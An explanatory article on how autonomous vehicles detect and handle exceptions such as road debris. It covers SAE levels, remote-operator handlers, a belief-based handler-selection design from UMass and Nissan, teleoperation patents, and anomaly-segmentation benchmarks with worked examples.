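# How autonomous vehicles handle obstacles and situations they were not built for

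## What an exception is and who can handle it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, at least under some conditions, without anyone steering or watching the road. The hardware and software that do the driving are its automated driving system (ADS). The central part of an ADS is a planner, which calculates many times a second where the vehicle should go next. The planner gives good results only while certain assumptions hold, such as that the lane is passable, the traffic lights work, and the objects ahead are of kinds the software can recognise. An exception is a situation that breaks one of these assumptions.

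Researchers mostly call an exception a "corner case" or "edge case". *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) lists lost cargo, a wrong-way driver and a person who runs out from behind an obstruction, and treats the number of possible examples as infinite. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) still describes the endless variety of road situations as a major challenge, even with foundation models (large networks trained on very broad data) and end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a path.

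### A mattress in the lane

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van on a two-way road and is blocking the car's lane. Traffic is coming the other way, and the lanes are separated by a solid line that the car may not cross. A human driver waits for a gap and crosses the line anyway, but an ADS has to get through five steps.

The car must first detect that its ordinary planner, called the nominal planner, no longer has a good solution. It must then classify the problem, since a mattress that will stay put needs a different response from a bus that will pull away in half a minute. Next it has to choose a handler, which is a routine or person that controls the response or has a say in it. Some research systems choose based on how likely each explanation of the obstacle is, while others follow a fixed rule. The handler then resolves the situation, in this case by letting the car cross the solid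 line once the oncoming lane is empty. The last step, which is easy to overlook, is the return to normal driving, when a person or a piece of software has to decide that the exception is over and that the rule about solid lines applies again.

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a similar scene, in which a concrete barrier from a cargo truck lies in a lane with solid markings on both sides. The planner searches for the trajectory that makes the most progress along a reference path within a set of limits, including the left and right edges of a corridor and a stopping point the car may not pass. With the barrier in the lane, no trajectory within these limits lets the car move forward, so it stands still. After 25 seconds, the software calls a remote operator,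 who studies the camera images and draws a polygon that adds the road's shoulder to the corridor. The operator never steers the car. The planner computes a path through the wider corridor, and the operator approves it and watches the car drive it. The car returns to ordinary lane-following only when the operator signals it to.

Le Large and colleagues give timings for a related scenario, in which the car stops for a smoking manhole cover and the operator only has to move θ_stop further down the road. The car stops at 6 seconds, requests help at 31, receives the new limit at 57 and the approval at 61, and returns to normal driving at 78. It spent 55 of those 72 seconds waiting: 25 before the request went out, 26 while the operator worked out what was going on, and 4 for the new path and its approval. Driving past the manhole took the other 17. These timings come from a single simulated run,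 and human trials on real vehicles are still to come, so the 26 seconds are not a measurement of how fast operators work.

### The layers of an ADS and their assumptions

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides driving software into sensing, planning and acting. Sensing includes perception, which establishes where the car is and what surrounds it, and prediction, which estimates where the surrounding objects will go. Planning selects a behaviour, such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path and a speed profile along that path. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

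Each layer simplifies because no computer can reason in a fraction of a second through everything that might happen on a road. Perception sorts objects into the classes in its training data. Prediction assumes that an object moves as others in its class usually do, but a mattress may lie still or catch the wind. Planning treats lane lines and traffic rules as fixed limits. Control depends on the tyres gripping about as well as expected. On the road with the mattress, perception may fail to recognise the object and planning will fail because it treats the solid line as a fixed limit, even though every module is working as designed.

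*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the "closed-world assumption" in the perception layer, by which developers expect road data to follow the same statistical distribution as the training and testing data. Sensor data unlike the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The paper gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside what the developers meant to cover. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also miss a particular sign because the developers tuned its training for the highest overall score.

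Only the Chinese sign falls outside the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Exceptions can also occur within the ODD. The mattress, for example, may lie on an approved street, at an approved hour, in fine weather, so a car that checks only its map and the forecast will not detect a problem.

An end-to-end network has no separate modules for an engineer to inspect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) holds that such a network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. If so, it presumably also contains the assumptions, in a form that is harder to find.

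### Strange objects, strange situations and faults

An unknown object is the classic exception. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* describes a shape on the road that could be an empty plastic bag, a heavy package or, at worst, a person in fancy dress. Depending on what it is, the right response ranges from driving over it to braking as hard as possible. More training data helps but cannot solve the problem permanently because, as *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) points out, new and modified objects keep appearing.

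In other exceptions the car recognises every object but still misjudges the situation, so a detector for unfamiliar objects would not identify them. Fraunhofer's example is a 50 mph sign between a freeway and its exit lane. Human drivers see from the context that it applies only to the exit, but a car may read the sign correctly and slow down on the freeway. Such exceptions can also arise from a combination of ordinary conditions. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) constructs one from heavy rain, a tight bend, a speed of at least 100 km/h and a braking vehicle three places ahead.

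*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* puts faults in the vehicle itself in their own class, but they can be hard to distinguish from external conditions in the sensor data. Hodge and colleagues list a camera that produces blurred images as one cause of covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the correct label for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. They also list fog beyond what the designers anticipated, and a classifier may have difficulty telling the two apart. Duplicate hardware and self-diagnosis can deal with many faults, but not with a mattress or a misleading sign, which are harder problems.

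### Who must respond: the SAE levels

J3016, a document from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. For exceptions, the important difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who has to respond when the system cannot handle a situation.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in at once when needed, with or without a warning. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 3 driver may stop supervising but must be ready to resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as an example of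 when this might happen. SAE International (2016) specified that the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. A Level 4 system must cope without anyone ready to take over.

The system must manage the fallback, the action that follows when the nominal planner can no longer do the job. The fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In practice, the division between Levels 3 and 4 is not sharp. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 revision of J3016 allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and for some alerts to people in the car at Level 4.

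J3016's list of fallback triggers has a gap. Brettin and colleagues note that the standard names two: a system failure that affects driving, and an exit from the ODD. Read literally, neither covers a mattress in front of a working car on a sunny day, unless the ODD excludes debris.

### The handlers and the time they need

Six kinds of handler are available. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

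| Handler | Response to the mattress | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer, a separate check on the planner | Brakes if the planned path leads into the mattress or an oncoming car | Milliseconds to tenths of a second |
| Automated routine | Waits for a gap, crosses the line and returns to the lane | Under a second to start, then seconds or longer to complete |
| Person in the driver's seat | Takes the wheel and drives round | Several seconds or more |
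| Remote adviser | Tells the ADS that it may use the shoulder or the other lane | Tens of seconds |
| Remote driver | Steers the car round from a distant desk | Tens of seconds to begin, then a constant link |
| Field crew | Removes the mattress or drives the car away | Tens of minutes |

The faster handlers work with the least understanding of the scene. A safety layer can stop a car short of a mattress without identifying it, but without that understanding it cannot determine whether crossing a solid line is acceptable. People can make that judgment, but they are slow. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 360 metres in the 26 seconds that the simulated operator needed. A remote operator therefore cannot respond in time when a mattress falls off the van directly ahead, so the automatic handlers first have to bring the car to a state in which a person has time to think.

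A remote adviser and a remote driver may use the same equipment, so Shi and colleagues distinguish them by which layer of the ADS receives their input. If the input goes to sensing or planning, the ADS still drives and the person is giving remote assistance. If it goes directly to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. Someone using a steering wheel may therefore only be giving assistance, because the car's software could treat a turn of the wheel as a hint that the object ahead needs avoiding. At the robotaxi company Waymo (2024), advice mainly takes the form of questions and answers, for instance about an odd arrangement of cones. The distinction also affects how much a slow connection matters. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds at American operators. Such delays are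 serious for someone who is steering but trivial for an adviser, who needs much longer than that to understand the scene.

Shi and colleagues point out that if an adviser declares an area drivable where the car has detected an object, the car may ignore the object and be less able to avoid a collision. They therefore want the adviser to watch continuously until the car is back within its ODD.

Sometimes nobody can restart the trip remotely, for example after a crash or a technical defect. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), the remote operator then shuts down the ADS, and the car waits for people on the ground. This handover also needs coordination. In Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*, the University of South Carolina researcher Bryant Walker Smith was surprised that nobody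 had ordered the car to stay where it was until the roadside crew could take over.

### Missed exceptions, false alarms and unsafe stops

A handler is useful only if the car calls it. In a missed exception, the car treats the situation as ordinary driving and doesn't call a handler. A false alarm is a call made when the nominal planner could have continued safely.

The 25-second rule of Le Large and colleagues catches only exceptions that bring the car to a standstill. A car that fails to recognise wet concrete drives into it without stopping first, so the rule takes effect too late. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman assumes for the sake of argument that cars always recognise when to wait for help, but acknowledges that this may be optimistic. A shorter waiting time would make a car stopped by a mattress call for help sooner, but it would also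 cause unnecessary calls at red lights and in traffic jams, where Le Large and colleagues suggest a longer wait.

A runtime monitor, which checks whether the system's assumptions still hold as the car drives, could raise the alarm earlier, but it has to be extremely accurate. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would still produce one false alarm for every 28 hours of driving, or about 36 an hour across a thousand cars driving at once. Novelty alone is also a poor reason to raise an alarm. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image, which the system cannot predict but which has no bearing on the driving. The paper therefore reserves the term "corner case" for a relevant object, in a relevant location, that the system cannot predict.

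A car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle, so it isn't always safe to tolerate false alarms and stop whenever in doubt. Several researchers from the Brettin and colleagues paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback can be unsafe. They stress that a minimal risk condition may still carry unacceptable risk.

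Brettin and colleagues' worst case is a construction site outside the car's ODD, which the car crosses with a remote operator's help. If the link fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the ADS is in a place its stopping manoeuvre was not designed for. They would permit remote operation only where a dedicated system on board can still bring the car to an adequate stop.

Regulators have faced the same difficulty. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The drafts refer to a "mitigated" risk condition, a weaker term than "minimal". In April, SAE had objected in a comment on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the draft did not define an unsafe location or require a report when a car completed its stop in one.

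## A handler for each kind of obstacle (UMass and Nissan, 2019)

Once a car has stopped safely behind an obstacle, it still has to get past, and how best to do that depends on what the obstacle will do next. A parked car will stay where it is, a garbage truck will move off and stop again a few houses further on, and a dog is unpredictable. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) presents a design for a car that continually estimates which kind of obstacle it faces and starts a different handler for each. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and a Nissan laboratory in Silicon Valley, tested the design in simulation and on a prototype car.

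Researchers at UMass and Nissan divide obstacles into three classes. A static obstacle never moves, a dynamic obstacle stops and goes repeatedly, and an erratic obstacle behaves unpredictably. "Metareasoning" in the paper's title means reasoning about which decision-making program should be in charge. The estimate of an obstacle's class is used to select the program that steers the car.

### Estimating what is in the way

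The car cannot observe an obstacle's class directly. It has only clues, such as whether the object has just moved. The standard mathematical model for choosing actions under this kind of uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts:

- a set of states S that the world may be in
- a set of actions A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
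- a reward function R, which values each such step
- a set of observations Ω
- an observation function O(a, s′, ω), the probability of observing ω after action a has led to s′

Because the true state is hidden, the car stores a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) = η · O(a, s′, ω) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how likely each state is after the action. The factor O then raises the probability of states in which the new observation is likely and lowers the probability of the others. The constant η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

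The numbers in this example are invented. A car has stopped behind an obstacle and starts with beliefs of 0.5 that it is static, 0.3 that it is dynamic and 0.2 that it is erratic. The car waits for a moment and its sensors register movement. The chance of that is 0.05 for a static obstacle (sensors make mistakes), 0.6 for a dynamic one and 0.9 for an erratic one. An obstacle doesn't change its class while the car waits, so the sum in the formula is just the old belief. Multiplying each old belief by the matching chance gives 0.025, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.385. Dividing by that total gives new beliefs of about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. A single sign of movement almost rules out a static obstacle, but leaves the other two classes equally likely.

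### Programs, signals and profiles

Svegliato and colleagues add three sets to the POMDP. The first contains the exceptions, including "no exception" for normal operation. The second contains the decision processes, the programs that can take control of the car: the nominal planner, the automated handlers and a human-assistance handler that gives control to the driver. The third contains the indicators, which are signals a program returns after it runs. In the car, these signals show success or failure, whether an obstacle is blocking the way and whether it is moving.

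A state in the extended model combines an exception with an ordinary fact about the situation, which for the car is how long it has waited (none, short, medium or long). The car can start one of the programs, or it can gather more evidence by waiting or edging forward. The nominal planner runs for a fixed period before the upper level checks the belief again, whereas a handler runs until it ends itself. The handler's closing indicator then updates the belief, as the movement did in the example. When the belief points to "no exception", the nominal planner resumes and the car returns to normal driving.

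The upper level doesn't need to know how a program works inside. Four profiles summarise each one:

- The transition profile gives the probability of each ordinary state after the program has run, for example a longer wait.
- The exception profile gives the probability of each exception afterwards, including none.
- The cost profile gives the expected cost of running the program.
- The indicator profile gives the probability of each signal that the program may return.

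An engineer can therefore replace a handler with a better one, or with fixed rules from a driving expert, and change only its profiles. The choice of program depends on how accurate the profiles are. If the exception profile overstates how often passing a garbage truck succeeds, the car will pass garbage trucks too often.

The human-assistance handler is the default for every exception that has no handler of its own. Svegliato and colleagues expect the car to rely on it less as engineers add handlers, and they recommend that each new handler cover a broad class of obstacles. Engineers still have to think of those classes in advance. In *Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (2022), Vats, Likhachev and Kroemer argue that hand-written recovery routines are enough in relatively benign settings but cannot cover tasks such as opening doors or assembling furniture,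 where a robot can fail in too many ways. Their robots first discover how they can fail, then learn how to recover. City driving seems closer to these tasks than to the benign settings, but a car can't safely discover its failures by trial and error.

### Three handlers from one model

All three obstacle handlers use the same small model, a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the car tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost when its actions have uncertain results. The goal here is to get past the obstacle. Each state specifies the car's position (obstructed, passing, passing with caution, in collision or unobstructed), whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open, and whether the obstacle is still blocking, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. The car can stop, edge, go, pass, or pass with caution, and each step costs one unit until it is past the obstacle.

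The handlers differ only in the probability that the obstacle will stop blocking the way. This probability is low for a static obstacle, so waiting wastes time and the best policy is to pass at once. It is medium for a dynamic obstacle, so the handler passes with caution, and high for an erratic obstacle, so the handler waits for it to leave.

This makes the handlers easy to understand, but much depends on how obstacles are classified. A horse that refuses to leave the lane behaves erratically but is, for practical purposes, a static obstacle. The erratic handler would wait for it on the assumption that it will soon move.

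### Choosing between a handler and a person

Some mistakes are much worse than others, so the choice of program should depend on their costs as well as on the belief. The table continues the example, again with invented numbers. It gives the cost of each choice for each true class of obstacle, and the expected cost under the beliefs of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47.

| Choice | Static | Dynamic | Erratic | Expected cost |
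|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 12 | 120 | 200 | 150 |
| Pass with caution | 15 | 15 | 100 | 55 |
| Wait for it to move | 200 | 40 | 12 | 37 |
| Call the driver | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Calling the driver never has the lowest penalty when the class is known. It is the best choice here because its penalty is the same for every class, while every automated handler has a high penalty if the car has the class wrong. If the penalty for a call were 40 units, perhaps because the driver was slow to respond, the car would start the erratic handler and wait.

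A second look may be better than either. If the obstacle moves again, the beliefs become roughly 0.00, 0.40 and 0.60, and the erratic handler's expected cost drops to 24. If it stays still, they become 0.21, 0.63 and 0.16, and passing with caution has an expected cost of about 28. Both are below 30, so the car would no longer need the driver. The average expected cost after a second look, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 25, so looking again is worthwhile if it costs less than about 5 units. The full POMDP makes this calculation over many steps, which is why its actions include waiting and edging forward.

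### The case against one combined model

A simpler design would put the route, the obstacles and the manoeuvres into one large POMDP and solve it once. Svegliato and colleagues reject this because the model would be too large. With one route state for each of N intersections and 40 states for each of n obstacle problems, it would have N × 40ⁿ states. For 30 intersections and three classes of obstacle, that is 30 × 40³, or 1.92 million states, which they say even the best solvers cannot handle. A fourth class would raise the total to almost 77 million. Their own design has 166 states, with 30 for the route, 40 for each of three handlers and 16 at the upper level (four waiting times by four exceptions).

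The comparison exaggerates the advantage of separate handlers. The figure of 40³ comes from combining a static, a dynamic and an erratic obstacle that are all present at once, each with its own position and lane variables. The introspective car cannot handle such combinations either, and Svegliato and colleagues leave interacting exceptions to future work. A combined model limited to one obstacle at a time would need about 30 × 40 × 3 = 3,600 states. It would still be harder to build and check than separate handlers, but its size would not rule it out in the same way.

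A planner can also use a large POMDP without solving all of it. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) treats freeway driving as a single POMDP whose hidden states describe other drivers, and approximates solutions by sampling possible futures. The better argument for separate handlers is probably that engineers can write, test and replace them one at a time.

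### Twelve obstacles on one route

Svegliato and colleagues tested the design on a route with three static, three dynamic and three erratic obstacles, plus three unrecognised ones that only the driver could handle. They started with a car that had no handlers and added them one by one. An "incident" is an exception that ends in a collision or endless waiting.

| Handlers available | Incidents | Transfers to the driver | Time under autonomous control | Route time |
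|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Driver, static | 0 | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic, erratic | 0 | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

With all the handlers in place, the driver is in control for about 94 seconds instead of 365, and the trip is two and a half minutes shorter. The handlers are not much quicker than a person at getting past an obstacle. They take 12.3 seconds for a static obstacle, 15.1 for a dynamic one and 12.5 for an erratic one, while the driver takes 14.7 for an unrecognised one. The trip is shorter because the car avoids handovers. Transferring control safely took 8.0 seconds on this vehicle, and each transfer avoided saves about 16.7 seconds, roughly the time for one handover to the driver and one back, so a car with a faster handover would gain less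 from the same handlers.

The number of transfers falls by exactly three with each added handler, so every obstacle of a known class reached the right handler. The results show the benefit of correct identification. They don't show how often the car would identify obstacles correctly on a real street, or what would happen if it started the static handler behind a garbage truck that was about to pull away. The road demonstration used a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. It showed that the software could run on a real vehicle, but three encounters are too few to estimate an error rate.

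### A proof and a permanent obstacle

Svegliato and colleagues also offer a proof that the car can complete its route. They call a handler strong if it is guaranteed to handle its exception in every state, conditionally strong if the guarantee holds only in some states, and weak otherwise. A system is robust if, for every exception that can arise in each state, it has a handler guaranteed to deal with that exception there. They argue that each obstacle handler is strong and that the car is therefore robust.

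The proof covers only obstacles that the car can detect and identify. This is a large restriction because the belief update is poor at revealing that an object belongs to none of the listed classes. The car's four exceptions are no obstacle, static, dynamic and erratic, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the car starts with equal beliefs in the three obstacle classes, and an object fits all three badly, with invented likelihoods of 0.001 for static and 0.0001 for each of the others. After rescaling, the belief that the object is static is 0.83, although static is only the least bad fit. The tiny total before rescaling would show that all three classes fit badly, but the updated belief no longer contains that information. The car would need a separate detector for unknown objects.

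The argument can fail even when the car identifies the obstacle correctly. The proof sketch relies on the Stop action, which always lets the car stay out of trouble and reach its goal "once the obstacle is no longer blocking". But the paper defines a static obstacle as one that remains stopped permanently. If a lane beside it is open, or will open at some point, the car can pass and the argument holds. If a fallen tree blocks a one-lane road between two walls, however, neither adjacent lane will ever open, and the model treats infinite waiting as a dead end. None of the five actions lets the car reverse or turn round, so no policy reaches the goal.

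The static handler is therefore at most conditionally strong, and the guarantee fails for this road. In practice, the car could sensibly call its driver, who could back out and take another street, but this does not make the theorem hold because the definition of robustness counts only automated handlers. Assuming that a blocked lane always reopens eventually could repair the theorem, as could adding a handler that finds another route.

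The claim that stopping always avoids dead ends is also doubtful when the car is halfway through a pass. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), later work by the same group, describes a car that must enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. The car may not see an oncoming vehicle until it has edged out, and by then the vehicle behind may have moved up and blocked it from reversing. According to the paper, the car can no longer safely stop there and wait for an answer.

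### Nissan's rule for calling a remote operator

In the 2019 design, the car hands over to a driver sitting in it. Nissan was also working at the time on cars with no driver to take over, and Witwicki, one of the five authors, is among the inventors on a patent for such cars. *Teleoperation for exception handling* (Pedersen, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2021) defines an exception as a situation in which the car must suspend some driving norm to make progress. A stopped truck is an ordinary obstruction if there is a free lane in the same direction, but an exception if the car would have to use the oncoming lane.

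When the planned path has been blocked for some time, the software calculates a second path with the traffic norms relaxed. It then estimates the risk of following that path without human supervision. For each possible outcome i, such as the truck pulling away while the car is alongside, it multiplies the likelihood P_i by a "social cost" C_i and keeps the largest product:

risk = max_i (P_i × C_i)

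If the risk is below a threshold, the car drives the second path on its own. Otherwise it stops behind the obstruction and sends the path to a remote operator, who can approve it, draw a different one, or tell the car to wait. If the obstruction clears first, the car can withdraw the request.

Like the belief in the 2019 paper, the likelihoods often concern whether a stopped vehicle will move. The patent's clues are flashing hazard lights, traffic cones, the length of the stop, a nearby intersection, and whether the vehicle was moving earlier. A broken-down car with cones behind it and a clear view ahead gives a medium risk, and the autonomous car passes it on its own. A van unloading near the top of a hill gives a high risk because the car can't see what is coming. A person standing almost still near two stopped vehicles also gives a high risk, because they might be a police officer directing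 traffic. Even if that is unlikely, ignoring an officer is serious enough that the likelihood multiplied by the severity can still exceed the threshold.

Unlike the expected costs in the 2019 design, the maximum does not account for several risks adding up. With a threshold of 5, one bad outcome with a product of 6 brings in an operator, but four bad outcomes with products of 4 each do not, although together they are more worrying. The patent also gives a simpler version with three grades of likelihood and three of consequence. This version rates a low likelihood combined with a high consequence as "yellow", and in the patent's example the car handles yellow situations alone, so a small chance of a very serious crash would not be enough to call a person.

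Pedersen and colleagues support the idea with a three-hour drive around San Francisco, in which a car met 19 exceptions and a remote operator needed about a minute for each. They estimate that roughly half fell below the risk threshold, so the car could have resolved them itself. In many of the others, the operator would only have to approve a path. They therefore suggest that one operator could look after 40 cars instead of 10.

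The patent correctly states that 19 minutes of help in 180 is about 11% of the time, but its printed calculation divides 360 minutes by 19. It also concludes that 450,000 taxis with one operator for every ten cars would need 450 operators, when the correct figure is 45,000. More importantly, at the measured rate, ten cars would generate 190 minutes of work in a 180-minute shift. If the number of calls and the time per call were both halved, 40 cars would generate the same 190 minutes. In either case, the operator would have no spare time and cars would have to queue. The figure of one half shows only that those exceptions scored below the threshold, not that the car would have handled them safely.

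*Mobility Manager Trainer for Improved Autonomy in Exception Handling* (Poulet, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020), a second Nissan application from 2019, places a remote computer system between the car and the operator. The car sends its data to this system, which may have better software and information from other vehicles nearby. The system proposes a solution and calculates a confidence level for it. A person must check the solution before it goes to the car unless the confidence level is above a threshold. A second person can review the answer afterwards, and the system learns from the corrections. Besides obstacles, the exceptions include lost property, misbehaving passengers and declined credit cards.

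### Learning from the operator's answers

In both patent filings, an engineer chooses a threshold in advance. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* replaces that threshold with a policy that the system learns from people's responses. The paper defines four levels of autonomy: a person does the task, a person approves each action beforehand, a person supervises and can override, or the system acts alone. The system estimates how a person would respond at each level and picks the most efficient level overall. It has to ask permission before it tries a level that its current limits forbid.

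In the oncoming-lane example, the permitted levels change during the manoeuvre. Before the car leaves its lane, it must ask for approval or hand over control. Once it is in the oncoming lane, waiting for approval would be dangerous, so a supervisor must be ready to take over instead. This addresses the problem that the Stop action left unsolved, but it requires a person who is already watching and can react quickly.

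*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* also tested the approach on a delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. In the first run of a repeated task, the robot asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By run 150, it never asked for approval, performing 87.5% of actions alone and leaving the other 12.5% to a person. The theory assumes that people give nearly the same answer each time they meet the same situation. It also measures the robot and the person together, so a supervisor who underrates the robot will limit its autonomy.

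Inconsistent answers from people can reveal that a robot's model is missing a feature. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that gets approval for half of its requests to open a closed door. The answers look random until the robot adds the door's size to its model and finds that people always approve light doors and always refuse heavy ones. The paper's software looks for such patterns and adds the missing feature itself. In a simulated delivery task, it correctly found features that the human supervisor was using and operated more efficiently than a version with a fixed model. A car could use the same method to learn that operators approve overtaking a stopped van on a flat road but not near the top of a hill. However, the software can only add features that the car's sensors or other data sources already supply.

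More recent research drops the list of exceptions. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a neural network on an exploring robot compresses the history of the robot's progress and a map of its surroundings into a set of numbers that serves as an implicit belief. The network uses these numbers to predict how well the robot would do alone and how well it would do with help. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether an obstacle is static, dynamic or erratic. The drawback is that an engineer can no longer tell what the robot took the obstacle to be, as they can in the 2019 design by finding the largest number in the belief.

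## Detecting objects that fit no known class

The car in the UMass and Nissan design has four possible explanations for whatever is in front of it and cannot detect when all four are wrong. Camera software has a similar problem. It commonly interprets images through semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every pixel to a class from a fixed list, such as road, car or person. If mattresses are not on the list, the network labels a mattress as something that is. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network labeling a tiger as a person with high confidence.

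Anomaly segmentation gives each pixel an anomaly score as well as a class. The score should be high wherever the image shows something that fits none of the known classes. When enough neighbouring pixels score above a threshold, the car can slow down or call a handler. Researchers use public sets of road images to compare methods for computing this score.

### What counts as an obstacle

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) put 37 kinds of object on streets and car parks around Stuttgart, including a pallet, a tyre, a soccer ball and a toy car, and filmed them from a moving car with a stereo camera. In every tenth frame, annotators outlined the obstacles pixel by pixel and marked the free road more roughly. A detector does well if it finds most obstacle pixels while flagging little free road. Because this measure favours large objects, the researchers also calculated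 how much of each object a detector covered. They ignored objects less than 5 cm high, which they treated as harmless. Of the 35 kinds of object in the test images, 26 also appear in the training images, so a method that learns from the training set has already seen most of the kinds it is tested on.

Blum and colleagues wanted to test detectors on objects absent from their training data, so they kept most of the test images secret. They pasted objects such as cows, sofas and boats into images from Cityscapes, a widely used set of street photographs from European cities that lacks such objects. Every three months, they added new objects from the web to a further set. To test detectors on real images, they used photographs from Lost and Found and labelled the whole scene, so that a false alarm on a building also counts against the detector. They removed sequences in which the hazard was a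 child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes already contains both. A detector succeeds if it ranks the pixels of the unfamiliar objects above all the others.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) splits the task into two, each with its own dataset. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web showing 26 kinds of unfamiliar object, which may be anywhere in the picture. Anything that clearly falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes counts as an anomaly. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them taken at night or in snow. Any object on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar, and pixels outside the road don't affect the score. At least three people reviewed each labelled image. Detectors are scored by object as well as by pixel, and an object counts as found when the detector's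 output overlaps it by more than a set fraction.

### Average precision and the false-positive rate

The usual pixel metrics come from a ranking of all pixels by anomaly score. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the detector flags. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at each obstacle pixel in the ranking. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags at the score threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels.

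Suppose an image has ten pixels, two of which show an obstacle, and the detector ranks those two first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so AP is their average, 0.75. To catch at least 95% of the obstacle pixels, the detector must catch both, which means flagging the top four. Those four include two of the eight ordinary pixels, so FPR95 is 25%. Chan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which is essentially the same as AP.

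Obstacles cover so little of a real image that a detector with a low FPR95 can still make many errors. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and ordinary road about 39%. The best detector in the 2021 results had an FPR95 of 0.8%, meaning that at the threshold where it flags 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flags 0.8% of road pixels. The flagged obstacle pixels make up 0.114% of the image area and the flagged road pixels about 0.31%, so only about 27% of the pixels it flags belong to an obstacle.

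### Scores from the classifier itself

The cheapest detectors use numbers that the segmentation network already produces. For each class k, the network calculates a raw value z_k, and the softmax function turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax anomaly score is 1 minus the largest probability, so it is high when no class stands out. The energy score uses the raw values directly:

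E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the raw values for three classes are 10, 5 and 4 at one pixel, and 3, −2 and −3 at another. Softmax gives the top class 99% at both pixels because it depends only on the differences between the values. The energy is about −10 at the first pixel and −3 at the second, and the higher energy at the second reflects its weaker evidence.

Both scores miss an unfamiliar object that produces a large value for a familiar class. On the real photographs in Fishyscapes, softmax had an AP of 1.8% and an FPR95 of 44.8%, while random scores had an AP of 0.3%. The extra information in the energy score doesn't always help. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports an AuPRC of 6.2% for energy and 7.3% for softmax on Lost and Found.

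### Training on outliers and unclaimed regions

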